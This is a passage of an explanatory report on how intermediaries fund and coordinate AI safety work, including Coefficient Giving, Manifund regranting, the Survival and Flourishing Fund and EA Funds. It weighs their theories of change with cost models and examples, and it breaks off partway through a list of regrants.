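# Theories of change for organisations that fund and coordinate AI safety work

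## What these organisations do and what a theory of change is

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Nonprofits, university groups and one-person projects that depend on donations do much of this work. Intermediaries are organisations that operate between these groups and their donors, and do little or no research of their own. They pass money to the groups or help them recruit, train and work together. The case for supporting an intermediary is that the money and people that go through it should lower the risk from AI by more than they would have done elsewhere.

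People who accept that claim give different reasons for it. Some think full-time teams of grantmakers (the people who find, investigate and recommend grants) choose better than donors can. Others would rather divide the decisions among many part-time judges, or think the main benefit is coordination and shared services. Sceptics would prefer donors to give directly, or to pay for results after they are achieved.

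### The path of a dollar

The largest stream of money in the field comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and their foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on recommendations from two outside organisations, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Coefficient's grantmakers usually find projects through Coefficient's own research, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds AI safety. The grantmaker investigates the project and recommends an amount. Under a recent rule change described in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant needs active approval from only one other person.

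Coefficient Giving's staff investigate grants, but the company they work for does not make grants itself, according to its *Our Structure*. The money may come from the Good Ventures Foundation, from a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose owner recommends where the money goes), or from one of the company's two sister bodies, a public charity and a social welfare organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes its role for Good Ventures as "outsourced foundation staff", and this role makes it the main example of an adviser to a large donor.

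In a pooled fund, several donors contribute money and shared decision-makers spend it, so no donor chooses the individual grants. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, also runs a private pooled fund. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Keeping some money unspent lets the managers respond to urgent requests without going back to the donors. Smaller donors can give to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened in August 2026 with about $1 million of seed money.

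Regranting splits the choice again by giving individual experts their own budgets. Manifund, the platform behind the bulletin, runs the best-known programme. A donor pays Manifund's registered charity and divides the sum among regrantors, who pick grantees and explain each grant in writing. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* asks donors to contribute 5% to its operating budget. Part of what donors get in return is a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes legal responsibility for the money. Many promising recipients are independent researchers or people between jobs, not registered charities, and Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that a grant to such a person from a donor-advised fund requires a fiscal sponsor.

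In a shared funding round, donors keep their money and the final say, but they consider the same applications and share the cost of the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the first to use the S-process, the procedure behind these rounds. Evaluators and donors state how they value successive amounts of money to each project, and software calculates the grants. The fund's 2025 round had twelve evaluators and a single donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*). Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, opened a similar platform to any number of funders. Each funder ranks projects, evaluators they trust, or both. If two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

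Suppose one funder has $10 million in the round and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The project receives $150,000, with about $66,700 from the larger funder and about $83,300 from the smaller one. Once all the funders approve the final allocation, they have two months to send the money.

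Coordinators and hosts work mainly with people and services. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, supports university AI safety groups through its Pathfinder programme and runs SPAR, a large research training programme. It also set up a residency for generalists together with Constellation, another organisation in the field. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, so the case for it depends on programmes that can take on more participants with few extra resources.

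Many organisations combine these forms. BlueDot Impact began by training people for AI safety careers and now also makes grants. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million programme funded by governments, companies and philanthropies. The project has announced its first 60 grantees.

### How much money moves

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (work that increases the number, skill or organisation of people in a field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it said it was on track for over $1 billion for the year, with $352 million in August alone. The table covers funders more widely, based on the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin, and its descriptions of each funder's form are condensed from the bulletin's profiles.

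| Funder | Form | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff, AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to large donors | $409M | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Foundation with a stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser, with pooled funds | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Grantmaking nonprofit | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund | no figure | $100M | 12 |
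| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Shared round | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared round | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund | about $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training body with grants | $0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Foundation's grant programme | no figure | about $10M | 2 |
| Manifund | Regranting and open platform | $6M | $8M | 2 |
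| Transformative AI Fund (before August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund) | Pooled fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with Coefficient accounting for more than half in both years. Neither total is a reliable measure of the field's size, because the same dollar can appear in two rows. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes its own grants. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Many entries are also estimates. BlueDot's 2026 figure extrapolates ten months of grants to a full year, and Longview's is a target from a hiring page that no longer exists. The OpenAI Foundation is not strictly an intermediary, since it gives its own money.

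Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, differs from Coefficient's own, $351 million, because the two cover different things. Manifund adds up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, $324.3 million from one for AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. The public lists omit Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Money is also committed before it is spent. For example, the $68 million that Coefficient's grantmakers recommended for the research group Epoch AI covers three years.

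### What a theory of change is

Totals like these measure activity. Connecting that activity to lower risk requires a theory of change, which sets out the chain of causes from what an organisation does to the result it wants, with the assumption behind each link. The idea comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss discussed a generation of American anti-poverty projects whose evaluators had counted outcomes such as school attendance and employment but had seldom examined the projects' underlying assumptions. She argued that every programme already rests on a theory about how and why it will work, even if nobody has written it down. An evaluator should set out that theory in detail, then collect evidence on each step to find where the theory fails.

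Her example is a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. For the course to work, they must hear of it, sign up, attend and learn. Employers must then have vacancies and be willing to hire them, and the trainees must stay in their jobs. People drop out at every step, which helps explain why even the best courses raised employment by only 5 to 10 percent. One scheme in San Diego won praise as a great success. After two years, about 6 percent more of its participants had work than in a comparison group, and some of that gain had faded by the fifth year.

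Weiss also allowed a programme to have several theories at once. A counsellor may help a young woman by advising her, by setting an example or by sending her to someone else, and an evaluator should follow each route until the evidence shows that its effects have stopped. Having several theories suits AI safety funders. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation has no "single theory of change" for how to make AI go well and diversifies its bets. He is referring to what grantees do about AI, so Coefficient still needs to explain what it adds by standing between donor and grantee.

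Writing a chain down does not guarantee that anyone tests it. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, reviewed six published theory-based evaluations and found that evaluators did not always connect their data to the programme's theory, although in at least one case the method revealed unnecessary parts of the programme. Looking back ten years after another of Weiss's essays, Patricia Rogers judged in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that such theories had become common and that evaluators often used them simplistically.

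### From a grant to lower risk

For an intermediary in AI safety, the chain starts with money or coordination, which leads to a better choice of projects or more capacity. That supports the grantees' work, which AI companies or governments then take up, lowering risk. For example, Manifund reports that in July 2023 its regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which began as a game. Both came to work on interpretability, which tries to explain what an AI model does from its internal workings.

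The step from money to a better choice depends on the intermediary finding opportunities that donors would miss, or checking them more reliably. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* says that finding and vetting grantees can take more time than an individual philanthropist has. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, treats people who can find and vet projects as scarcer than money. In Bloom's case, the step depends on the regrantors having noticed someone whom donors would have passed over.

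A coordinator has to assume that other groups will change how they work to use what it offers. Weiss found the same assumption in anti-poverty programmes and doubted it, because every study she knew of on coordinating public social services documented how hard it was to change how workers and agencies behaved. Small nonprofits that sign up by choice may be easier to coordinate than city departments, but this is also an assumption.

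A funder that expects a well-chosen grant to lead to useful work assumes that a lack of money was holding the grantee back, and that no other funder would have supplied it. Bloom used his grant for six months of research, during which he released a software library, SAE Lens, and worked with Google DeepMind on a set of interpretability tools. More money does not always help. Coefficient Giving itself reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and it notes that organisations need time to hire and expand.

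Uptake requires a company or government to want the result, be able to use it, and accept the expense or delay. The example gives its strongest evidence for this step, since DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's infrastructure and Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. The last step works only if what companies and governments adopt makes dangerous outcomes less likely and nothing offsets the gain, such as faster AI development. Manifund offers no measure of this. It also picked these grants from among its greatest successes, so they illustrate the chain but don't test it.

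Because every link has to hold, uncertainty compounds along the chain. If each of the four links independently had a 70% chance of holding, the whole chain would have a 0.7⁴, or about 24%, chance of holding. In some fields, existing research has already established part of the chain. Weiss observed that evaluators of anti-smoking programmes need only count the people who quit, because medical studies have established how quitting affects health. In AI safety, the link from a published paper or a trained researcher to a safer world is not as well established. Evaluators therefore have to look for evidence at several points along the chain, as they do in contribution analysis, a method for judging whether a programme helped bring about a result.

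### What an intermediary has to be worth

Even a chain that holds from end to end does not show that the intermediary was worth having, because the donors could have funded some of the same work without it. One equation sets out the comparison:

V = M × (b₁ − b₀) + N + H − C − T

V is the net value of having the intermediary, and M is the money it moves that donors would have given to AI safety anyway. b₁ is the value of each dollar given with the intermediary's help, and b₀ is the value each dollar would have had if donors had chosen alone. We measure value in units of b₀, so b₀ equals 1. Nobody observes b₀ directly, because donors who use an intermediary do not also make the choices they would have made without one.

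N is the value of new money, which reaches the field only because of the intermediary, minus the good that money would have done elsewhere. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes. N includes only the part of this that the donors would not have given to the same causes anyway.

H is help to grantees beyond the money. Coefficient Giving says it urges strong grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, and helps create organisations it thinks should exist. Such help takes staff time, and Berger's letter says that new grantees need far more staff time per dollar at the start, so a higher H tends to raise costs.

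C is the intermediary's running costs, whoever pays them, plus the donors' own time. Coefficient Giving advises donors free of charge, according to its *Partner With Us*, but its grantmakers' salaries still count towards C. For donors' time, Habryka suggests two or three hours for a funder who brings a trusted evaluator to the round, about ten for one who has to get to know the evaluators, and about fifty for one who picks projects directly.

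T is the applicants' time, which fees don't include. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, gave away $1 million, funding 33 of 581 applications, according to Manifund. If each of the 548 unsuccessful applicants had spent ten hours applying, at an assumed $50 an hour, their time would have cost $274,000, more than a quarter of the money given away. At 45 minutes each, it would have cost about $21,000. A short form, or one that several funders accept, can therefore save more than a lower fee would.

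In an invented round, donors make $20 million of grants through a platform that charges 5% on top, the standard rate at Lightcone Commons, where 3% goes to the platform and 2% to the evaluators. The fee is $1 million, so the donors spend $21 million in all. This example leaves out N, H and T and treats the fee as all of C. On their own, the donors could have put the whole $21 million into projects worth 1 per dollar. The round matches that if 20 × b₁ = 21, or b₁ = 1.05. The donors therefore break even if the chosen projects are 5% better per dollar than the ones they would have chosen themselves.

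If 1,000 applicants also spend ten hours each at $50 an hour, T comes to $500,000 and the projects must be 7.5% better than those the donors would have picked. If the evaluators choose projects that are 10% worse, the round loses $2 million of value on the grants, on top of the fee and the applicants' time.

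## The case for full-time grantmaking teams

Supporters of full-time grantmaking teams think AI safety is shorter of people who can find and check projects than of money. In their view, donors have set aside more money than these people can grant, so good projects wait or never start. If that is right, a grantmaking team can be worth its cost even when it chooses projects no better than the donors would, because the donors would not have made most of the grants that year.

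Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, made this argument in May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of that money depends on very few advisers. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have moved usually stays in an account for another year.

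*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Hazell spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. A looser definition that includes programme leaders and advisers gives 70 to 90. Manifund's staff counts add up to more, but they cover everyone who works on AI safety at each funder. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each directs $17 million to $33 million on average.

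Hazell had just spent two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team. He regularly saw it reject or delay proposals that plausibly met its standard because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He also thinks that more grantmakers would bring in new money, since donors give more readily when someone can vet the projects. Both men had an interest in making the job attractive, because Muehlhauser was recruiting and Hazell was about to join another funder, Astralis. Hazell's account of the backlog is first-hand, but he admits that many of the successes that impressed him most are too sensitive to describe.

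### Why the teams stay small

Hazell worked out from archived staff lists that Coefficient's programme staff grew by 2 to 2.5 times between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building more than doubled in 2025 alone.

Hazell gives several reasons for the slow hiring. A grantmaker influences large sums, and a busy manager cannot easily check the judgement behind a recommendation, whereas a research manager can review a paper before it is shared. People with enough experience to manage others are the hardest to find, and without them a team can take on few beginners. Hazell also thinks Coefficient Giving has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. Pay is another obstacle, since some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, according to Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger.

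Outsiders also have trouble learning the work. In *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, three participants in a writing residency point out that policy researchers publish their reasoning, while grantmakers keep theirs in private documents. They propose a fellowship in which newcomers would read those documents and help with daily work. One commenter suggests it would be quicker to recruit experienced grantmakers from other fields and teach them about AI.

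### Passive grantmaking

Passive grantmaking starts when a proposal arrives. The grantmaker investigates the applicant and the plan, then decides whether the project is worth funding. At this stage the grantmaker adds value by turning down weak projects and spotting good ones that look unpromising on paper.

The grantmaker can then change the project. Hazell describes asking applicants for a budget that expands one part of the work and cuts another, tying the second half of a grant to milestones, or suggesting a hire that the applicant had not considered. Finally, the grantmaker writes a recommendation to the senior staff who approve grants. It has to argue for the project, because what looks obviously good to a specialist may not look so to a chief executive with many other duties. Hazell also spent about a third of his time on work outside grants, such as advising grantees on strategy and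 introducing people to each other.

Grantmakers handle renewals in a similar way, but with more attention to growth. Coefficient Giving says its staff encouraged grantees, including the technical safety lab Redwood Research, to come back with bigger plans. Two Coefficient Giving grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

A funder can also influence which applications it receives by publishing a request for proposals that describes the work it wants to pay for. Coefficient's technical AI safety team published one in 2025 and simplified its approval process for it. The team's giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and Berger credits the request with much of the growth.

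In 2026 Coefficient Giving sped up the rest of its AI grantmaking. It cut the usual sign-offs to one person besides the investigator, shortened investigations, and removed steps that had delayed grants clearly above its standard. Coefficient gives the example of an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

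### Active grantmaking

In active grantmaking, the funder starts work before there is a proposal. A grantmaker studies an area, decides which problems matter most and looks for one that nobody is working on. The grantmaker then outlines an organisation that could fill the gap and approaches people who might lead it. Once someone agrees, the grantmaker helps them plan, hire and get the first grant.

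Muehlhauser says Coefficient would like to start dozens of projects this way. They include a credible scorecard of AI companies, better technology for checking whether parties keep to an AI agreement, and more specialised outside auditors. He accepts that founders are also scarce, but thinks grantmakers can find more by spending longer searching. Much of his team's success has come from people outside its network.

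Supporters expect a full-time team to add the most by helping to start new organisations, which donors cannot do if they only choose among existing charities. Berger writes that many of Coefficient's best grants required it to recruit a founder or, in effect, incubate an organisation, and that these grants were far above its usual standard. New organisations can also take large sums, such as the $160 million for Resolution.

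Coefficient Giving opened a public call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, in September 2026. It asks for entrepreneurs who care more about solving large problems than about profit. Coefficient is also starting a network of talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals, approaching people directly, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organisations. It thinks many of the right people now work at leading AI companies. The programme is too new to have results.

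Active work takes so much staff time that Muehlhauser's team closed an open request for governance proposals to make room for it, though he says he would rather have had the staff to do both. A funder that starts from its own idea of what should exist can also miss projects it would never have thought to request, which is why EA Funds takes applications from anyone. Berger sees a related danger in funders who believe they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors.

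### The grant that became MATS

Berger and Hazell both cite the same early grant as one that paid off. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project later became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a research training programme. MATS began with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

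Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, recommended three grants totalling $195,000 for MATS when it was a two-month course of supervised research. It recommended three more, totalling $1,008,127, for the second cohort, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and admits 4 to 7% of applicants.

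MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger repeats the figure and discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. The figure is impressive, but because MATS is so selective, many of the people it admits might have entered the field anyway. MATS is also one success among hundreds of grants. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest, so a fair test would have to include the early grants that achieved little or nothing.

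### What one more grantmaker adds

Suppose Coefficient hires one more grantmaker, who grants $30 million in a year and costs $500,000, including managers' time. Suppose also that a dollar granted this year has a value of 1. The value the hire adds depends on what would otherwise have happened to the $30 million.

| Without the hire | Value of the $30M without the hire | Gain from the hire | Gain after costs |
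|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever spends the money | $0 | $30M | $29.5M |
| Coefficient spends it a year later, at 20% less value | $24M | $6M | $5.5M |
| Someone else gives it this year to equally good projects | $30M | $0 | −$0.5M |

Muehlhauser describes money that sits in an account for another year. This matches the middle row, where the hire is worth about a fifth of the headline figure. The 20% is an assumption, as nobody has measured how much value a year's delay loses. Coefficient Giving offers a reason to expect some loss: organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more to them than money in two years.

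The delay may also last longer than a year. If the team is still short-staffed next year, it will have to divide its time between the postponed money and new money. When each year of waiting reduces the remaining value by 20%, a delay of n years makes the hire worth 30 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) million dollars before costs, or $10.8 million for two years and $20.2 million for five. The longer the shortage lasts, the further the result moves from $6 million towards the top row.

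In the bottom row, the new grantmaker adds value only by choosing better projects than whoever would otherwise have given the money. If those projects were 10% better, that would add $3 million before costs. Coefficient's $500,000 figure also leaves out the value of the work the new hire would otherwise have done. In the middle row, taking the job does more good only if that other work would have been worth less than $5.5 million of grants.

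### Why known organisations still have gaps

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that money had to go unspent. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million well. The fund's evaluators investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that either this works and is easy, in which case Coefficient should be able to do it too, or it is hard, in which case the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

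Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups, but gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient likes might still be short of money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient expects from its other grants.
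- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion, and nobody has time to do so soon.

Only the last two reasons are shortages of staff. More grantmakers at Coefficient would not help an organisation whose plans fall below the standard. They would help one that wants to depend less on Coefficient only if they advised other donors. Muehlhauser did not say which reason applies to each group, so it is unclear how much of Alexander's $50 million a new hire could release. A commenter called Larks suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant.

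Muehlhauser replied that the fund's evaluators mostly respond to applications, while most of the new staff time on his own team would probably go into strategy and active grantmaking, which need much more time and context. That answers Alexander's comparison, but it makes the $30 million a less useful measure of a new hire. The value of someone who spends most of the year creating organisations depends on whether those organisations succeed.

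### How many grantmakers the field can use

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, thought the field might already have enough grantmakers. He extrapolated earlier estimates to about 1,400 people working on AI safety and assumed about 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. At around ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would look after fewer than three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work at AI companies or in government and need no grants, and he suspected that established groups need only a light review at renewal.

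A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb", speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low. In cb's view, the more useful comparison is with the people who could work in the field if funded, because drawing in new people is a large part of the job. Renewals can take time too, since grantmakers comment on plans and help with important hires. Abramovitch was not convinced, and answered that if there is plenty of money and too few good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

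A ratio of 28 workers per grantmaker would be a light load if grantmakers only processed applications from people already in the field, but if they mainly bring in people from outside, the size of the current workforce is a poor guide to how many grantmakers are useful. In the same discussion, Aaron Scher thought the field had lots of money and few strong applicants, so the value of another grantmaker depended on whether active grantmaking works. He expected it to be hard, because most field-building is hard, and had not seen evidence that justified confidence in it.

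Commenters were also puzzled that Coefficient could be so short of staff when so many people wanted the jobs. It had extended the deadline because too few people had applied, yet one commenter quoted a rejection email that put the final number of applications at more than 1,500. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient does not hire below a high standard of fit, partly because managers' time is scarce. Robi Rahman, who had asked about offering jobs to runners-up, replied that Coefficient should then hire more managers. Coefficient is therefore short of people whom it trusts with large sums and has enough managers to supervise, partly because it sets a high standard.

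### Whether to investigate less

A commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient did not investigate grants less thoroughly. Its grantmakers seemed to spend a long time forming their own detailed views, and a lower standard would let the same staff move more money. Buhl guessed the reason was that active grantmaking is more valuable, but doubted that too. In Buhl's experience with an incubator, founding one organisation yourself usually does more good than persuading other people to found two.

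Hazell said he could not fully answer the question, but his impression was that AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. Coefficient Giving's shorter investigations fit that impression. After those changes, Coefficient still called staff time the main limit on its impact, so quicker decisions had not ended the shortage of staff time by September 2026.

How thoroughly a funder should investigate grants depends again on what happens to the money it doesn't place this year. Suppose a grantmaker with $45 million can place $30 million after thorough investigations this year and the other $15 million next year, at 20% less value. The total value is 30 + 0.8 × 15 = $42 million. With quicker investigations, the same person could place all $45 million now. If the average grant is then 10% worse, the total value is $40.5 million, so the thorough approach is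 slightly better. But if the $15 million left over this year would never be spent, the thorough approach yields only $30 million, and the quicker one is much better.

This calculation leaves out grants that do harm beyond wasting money. One commenter cited Coefficient's grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked fairly terrible in hindsight. A funder can more safely reduce checks when renewing a familiar grantee's funding than when considering a project that might speed up AI development.

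### Funds for smaller donors

Someone with $500 to give cannot hire an adviser, but can join a pooled fund. EA Funds argues that an individual is likely to hear mainly about organisations with established networks and communications staff, which tend to need extra money least. A fund receives thousands of applications and spreads the cost of checks and payments over many grants. EA Funds accepts that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities on their own.

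Longview Philanthropy opened the Emerging Challenges Fund to the public in August 2022. In 2025 the fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants, according to Longview's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025). Besides applying the criteria for Longview's other grants, the managers asked whether a project had a public case that would appeal to a wide range of donors and whether it would benefit from having many funders. Support from 2,000 small donors can help a group show that it is independent of AI companies or one large foundation, in a way that another large cheque could not.

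The fund is now closing. Longview Philanthropy explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention, and that Longview's strength is in advising major donors. This fits the shortage argument, since small donors are among the first to lose access to staff time when it is scarce. The fund raised $1.5 million in 2025, a twentieth of what Muehlhauser expects one new grantmaker to move in a year.

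The Long-Term Future Fund also served individuals and new projects that needed small sums, which large funders often miss. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. Its managers mostly worked part-time and spent the rest of their week running organisations, doing research or working on policy.

The outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, disputes part of the case for full-time teams. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he writes that "evaluator hours" are not the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field more urgently needs to notice and act on important ideas that others underrate. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they rarely develop the deep understanding needed to be confident in an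 unpopular idea. He says full-time staff do help with the routine work of processing many small grants.

Parikh says the fund is closing because other funders now run large programmes in areas where it was once one of few, and because its managers have other work that they consider more valuable. Another reason is that some of the grants that excited him most, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, caused legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million will go to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

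EA Funds has given that successor a full-time team. It expects most grants to be below $150,000 and plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why. It chose a new name partly because the old fund's record reflected the judgement of people who have mostly left.

For the same reason, Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, will not apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one. Its Risks and Resilience Fund had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund since 2023. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators to replace them, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for assessment in 2026. It plans more evaluations for early 2027, including one of the Transformative AI Fund. Until then, small donors who want to support AI safety through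 a public fund can give to the Transformative AI Fund or to Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, neither of which Giving What We Can has evaluated.

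## The case for spreading funding decisions over many people

Some supporters of intermediaries agree that donors need help choosing projects, but would share the work among many people who have other jobs. A researcher who mentors students, or an engineer who knows several founders, often hears of a project before any funder does. An institution couldn't hire all these people, but it could give each a budget or ask each to rank projects.

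Suppose a full-time grantmaker has a 20% chance of hearing about a promising new project, while each of thirteen part-timers has only a 5% chance. If the part-timers' sources are independent, the chance that at least one of them hears of it is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Now suppose the part-timers belong to three circles, and everyone in a circle hears the same news. The chance drops to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which is lower than the full-time grantmaker's. The part-timers' advantage therefore depends on how much their networks differ, as well as on how many part-timers there are.

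### How regranting works

Manifund (2025) gave each of that year's regrantors at least $100,000 to spend without asking a committee. It wanted people who had spotted good projects early, could ideally spare five hours a month, and had contacts in places or subjects that other regrantors did not cover. It mostly avoided existing grantmakers, because they could probably have found money for their favourite projects anyway. Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy was an exception. Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000, so a regranting budget let him make small grants quickly, including some that Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

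A regrantor can pick a proposal from Manifund's website or approach someone and offer the money. Manifund encourages grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to people the regrantor knows but larger funders don't. An organisation that has already raised $1 million should be able to attract attention on its own. In urgent cases, the money can reach the grantee's bank account within a week of the recommendation. The regrantor publishes the reasons for the grant, which later funders can use in their own decisions.

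Manifund defends using part-time grantmakers by claiming that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. People tend to fund their best ideas first. A professional who has granted $30 million has already funded the ideas that looked best, whereas a part-timer can spend a whole budget on the one or two projects they know well. The part-timer can therefore make a better grant even if they are a worse judge overall.

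The claim is less convincing if professionals are leaving excellent projects unfunded for lack of time, as Muehlhauser says they are at Coefficient Giving. In that case, even the last $100,000 they grant goes to strong projects. But this shortage of time is also a reason for regranting, because Manifund can add judges without hiring, training or managing them.

Each regrantor distributes relatively little money, though. Thirteen regrantors gave a total of $2 million in 2025, an average of about $154,000 each. At that rate, it would take about 195 regrantors to move the $30 million that Muehlhauser expects from one new grantmaker in the first year. Regranting is better suited to giving people their first grants than to distributing very large sums.

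Manifund's programme, which began in 2023, followed a larger experiment. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave dozens of outside experts budgets to regrant. The programme lasted less than a year because the fund shut down that November, when FTX collapsed and the donors' money disappeared. Its failure is therefore little evidence of whether the regrantors chose well.

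### Early grants that worked

Manifund's best examples are people an ordinary application process could easily have missed. In October 2023 Joel Becker, one of its regrantors, learned that Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to even ask for a desk and access to AI models. Becker gave Long $7,200 so he could spend five weeks doing research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and run welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

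Becker and another regrantor also gave about $38,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology with two part-time staff and a budget of $35,000 a year. Becker argued that philanthropists avoided the subject, partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons. According to Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, ChinaTalk's newsletter then grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers and covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff.

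Dan Hendrycks made a larger grant of $190,000, which paid consultants to develop 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge. These became WMDP, a standard test for methods intended to make a model forget such knowledge. Manifund's biggest claim of success is for the research group Timaeus, and the strength of that claim depends on how much credit the first of several funders deserves.

Manifund found most of its examples by asking an AI system to rank its past grants and picking from near the top, so they are a poor guide to how a typical grant turned out. One of Richardson's favourite grants had a more ordinary result. Two regrantors gave $9,000 towards a 2024 survey of AI safety research, and other donors then gave $17,000, including $5,000 from Open Philanthropy. The survey came out but got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's edition, and the polished version for policymakers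 never came out. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less enthusiastic about the grant than Richardson was.

### Grants that other funders could have made

Richardson, who had just joined Manifund and called the review low-confidence, also picked three grants that seemed a poor fit for regranting:

- **Epoch AI, $200,000.** Leopold Aschenbrenner funded a pilot for a new AI benchmark. Epoch already had large funders, and the proposal gave few details because the project was confidential. Richardson also worried that AI companies could use new benchmarks to train more capable models.
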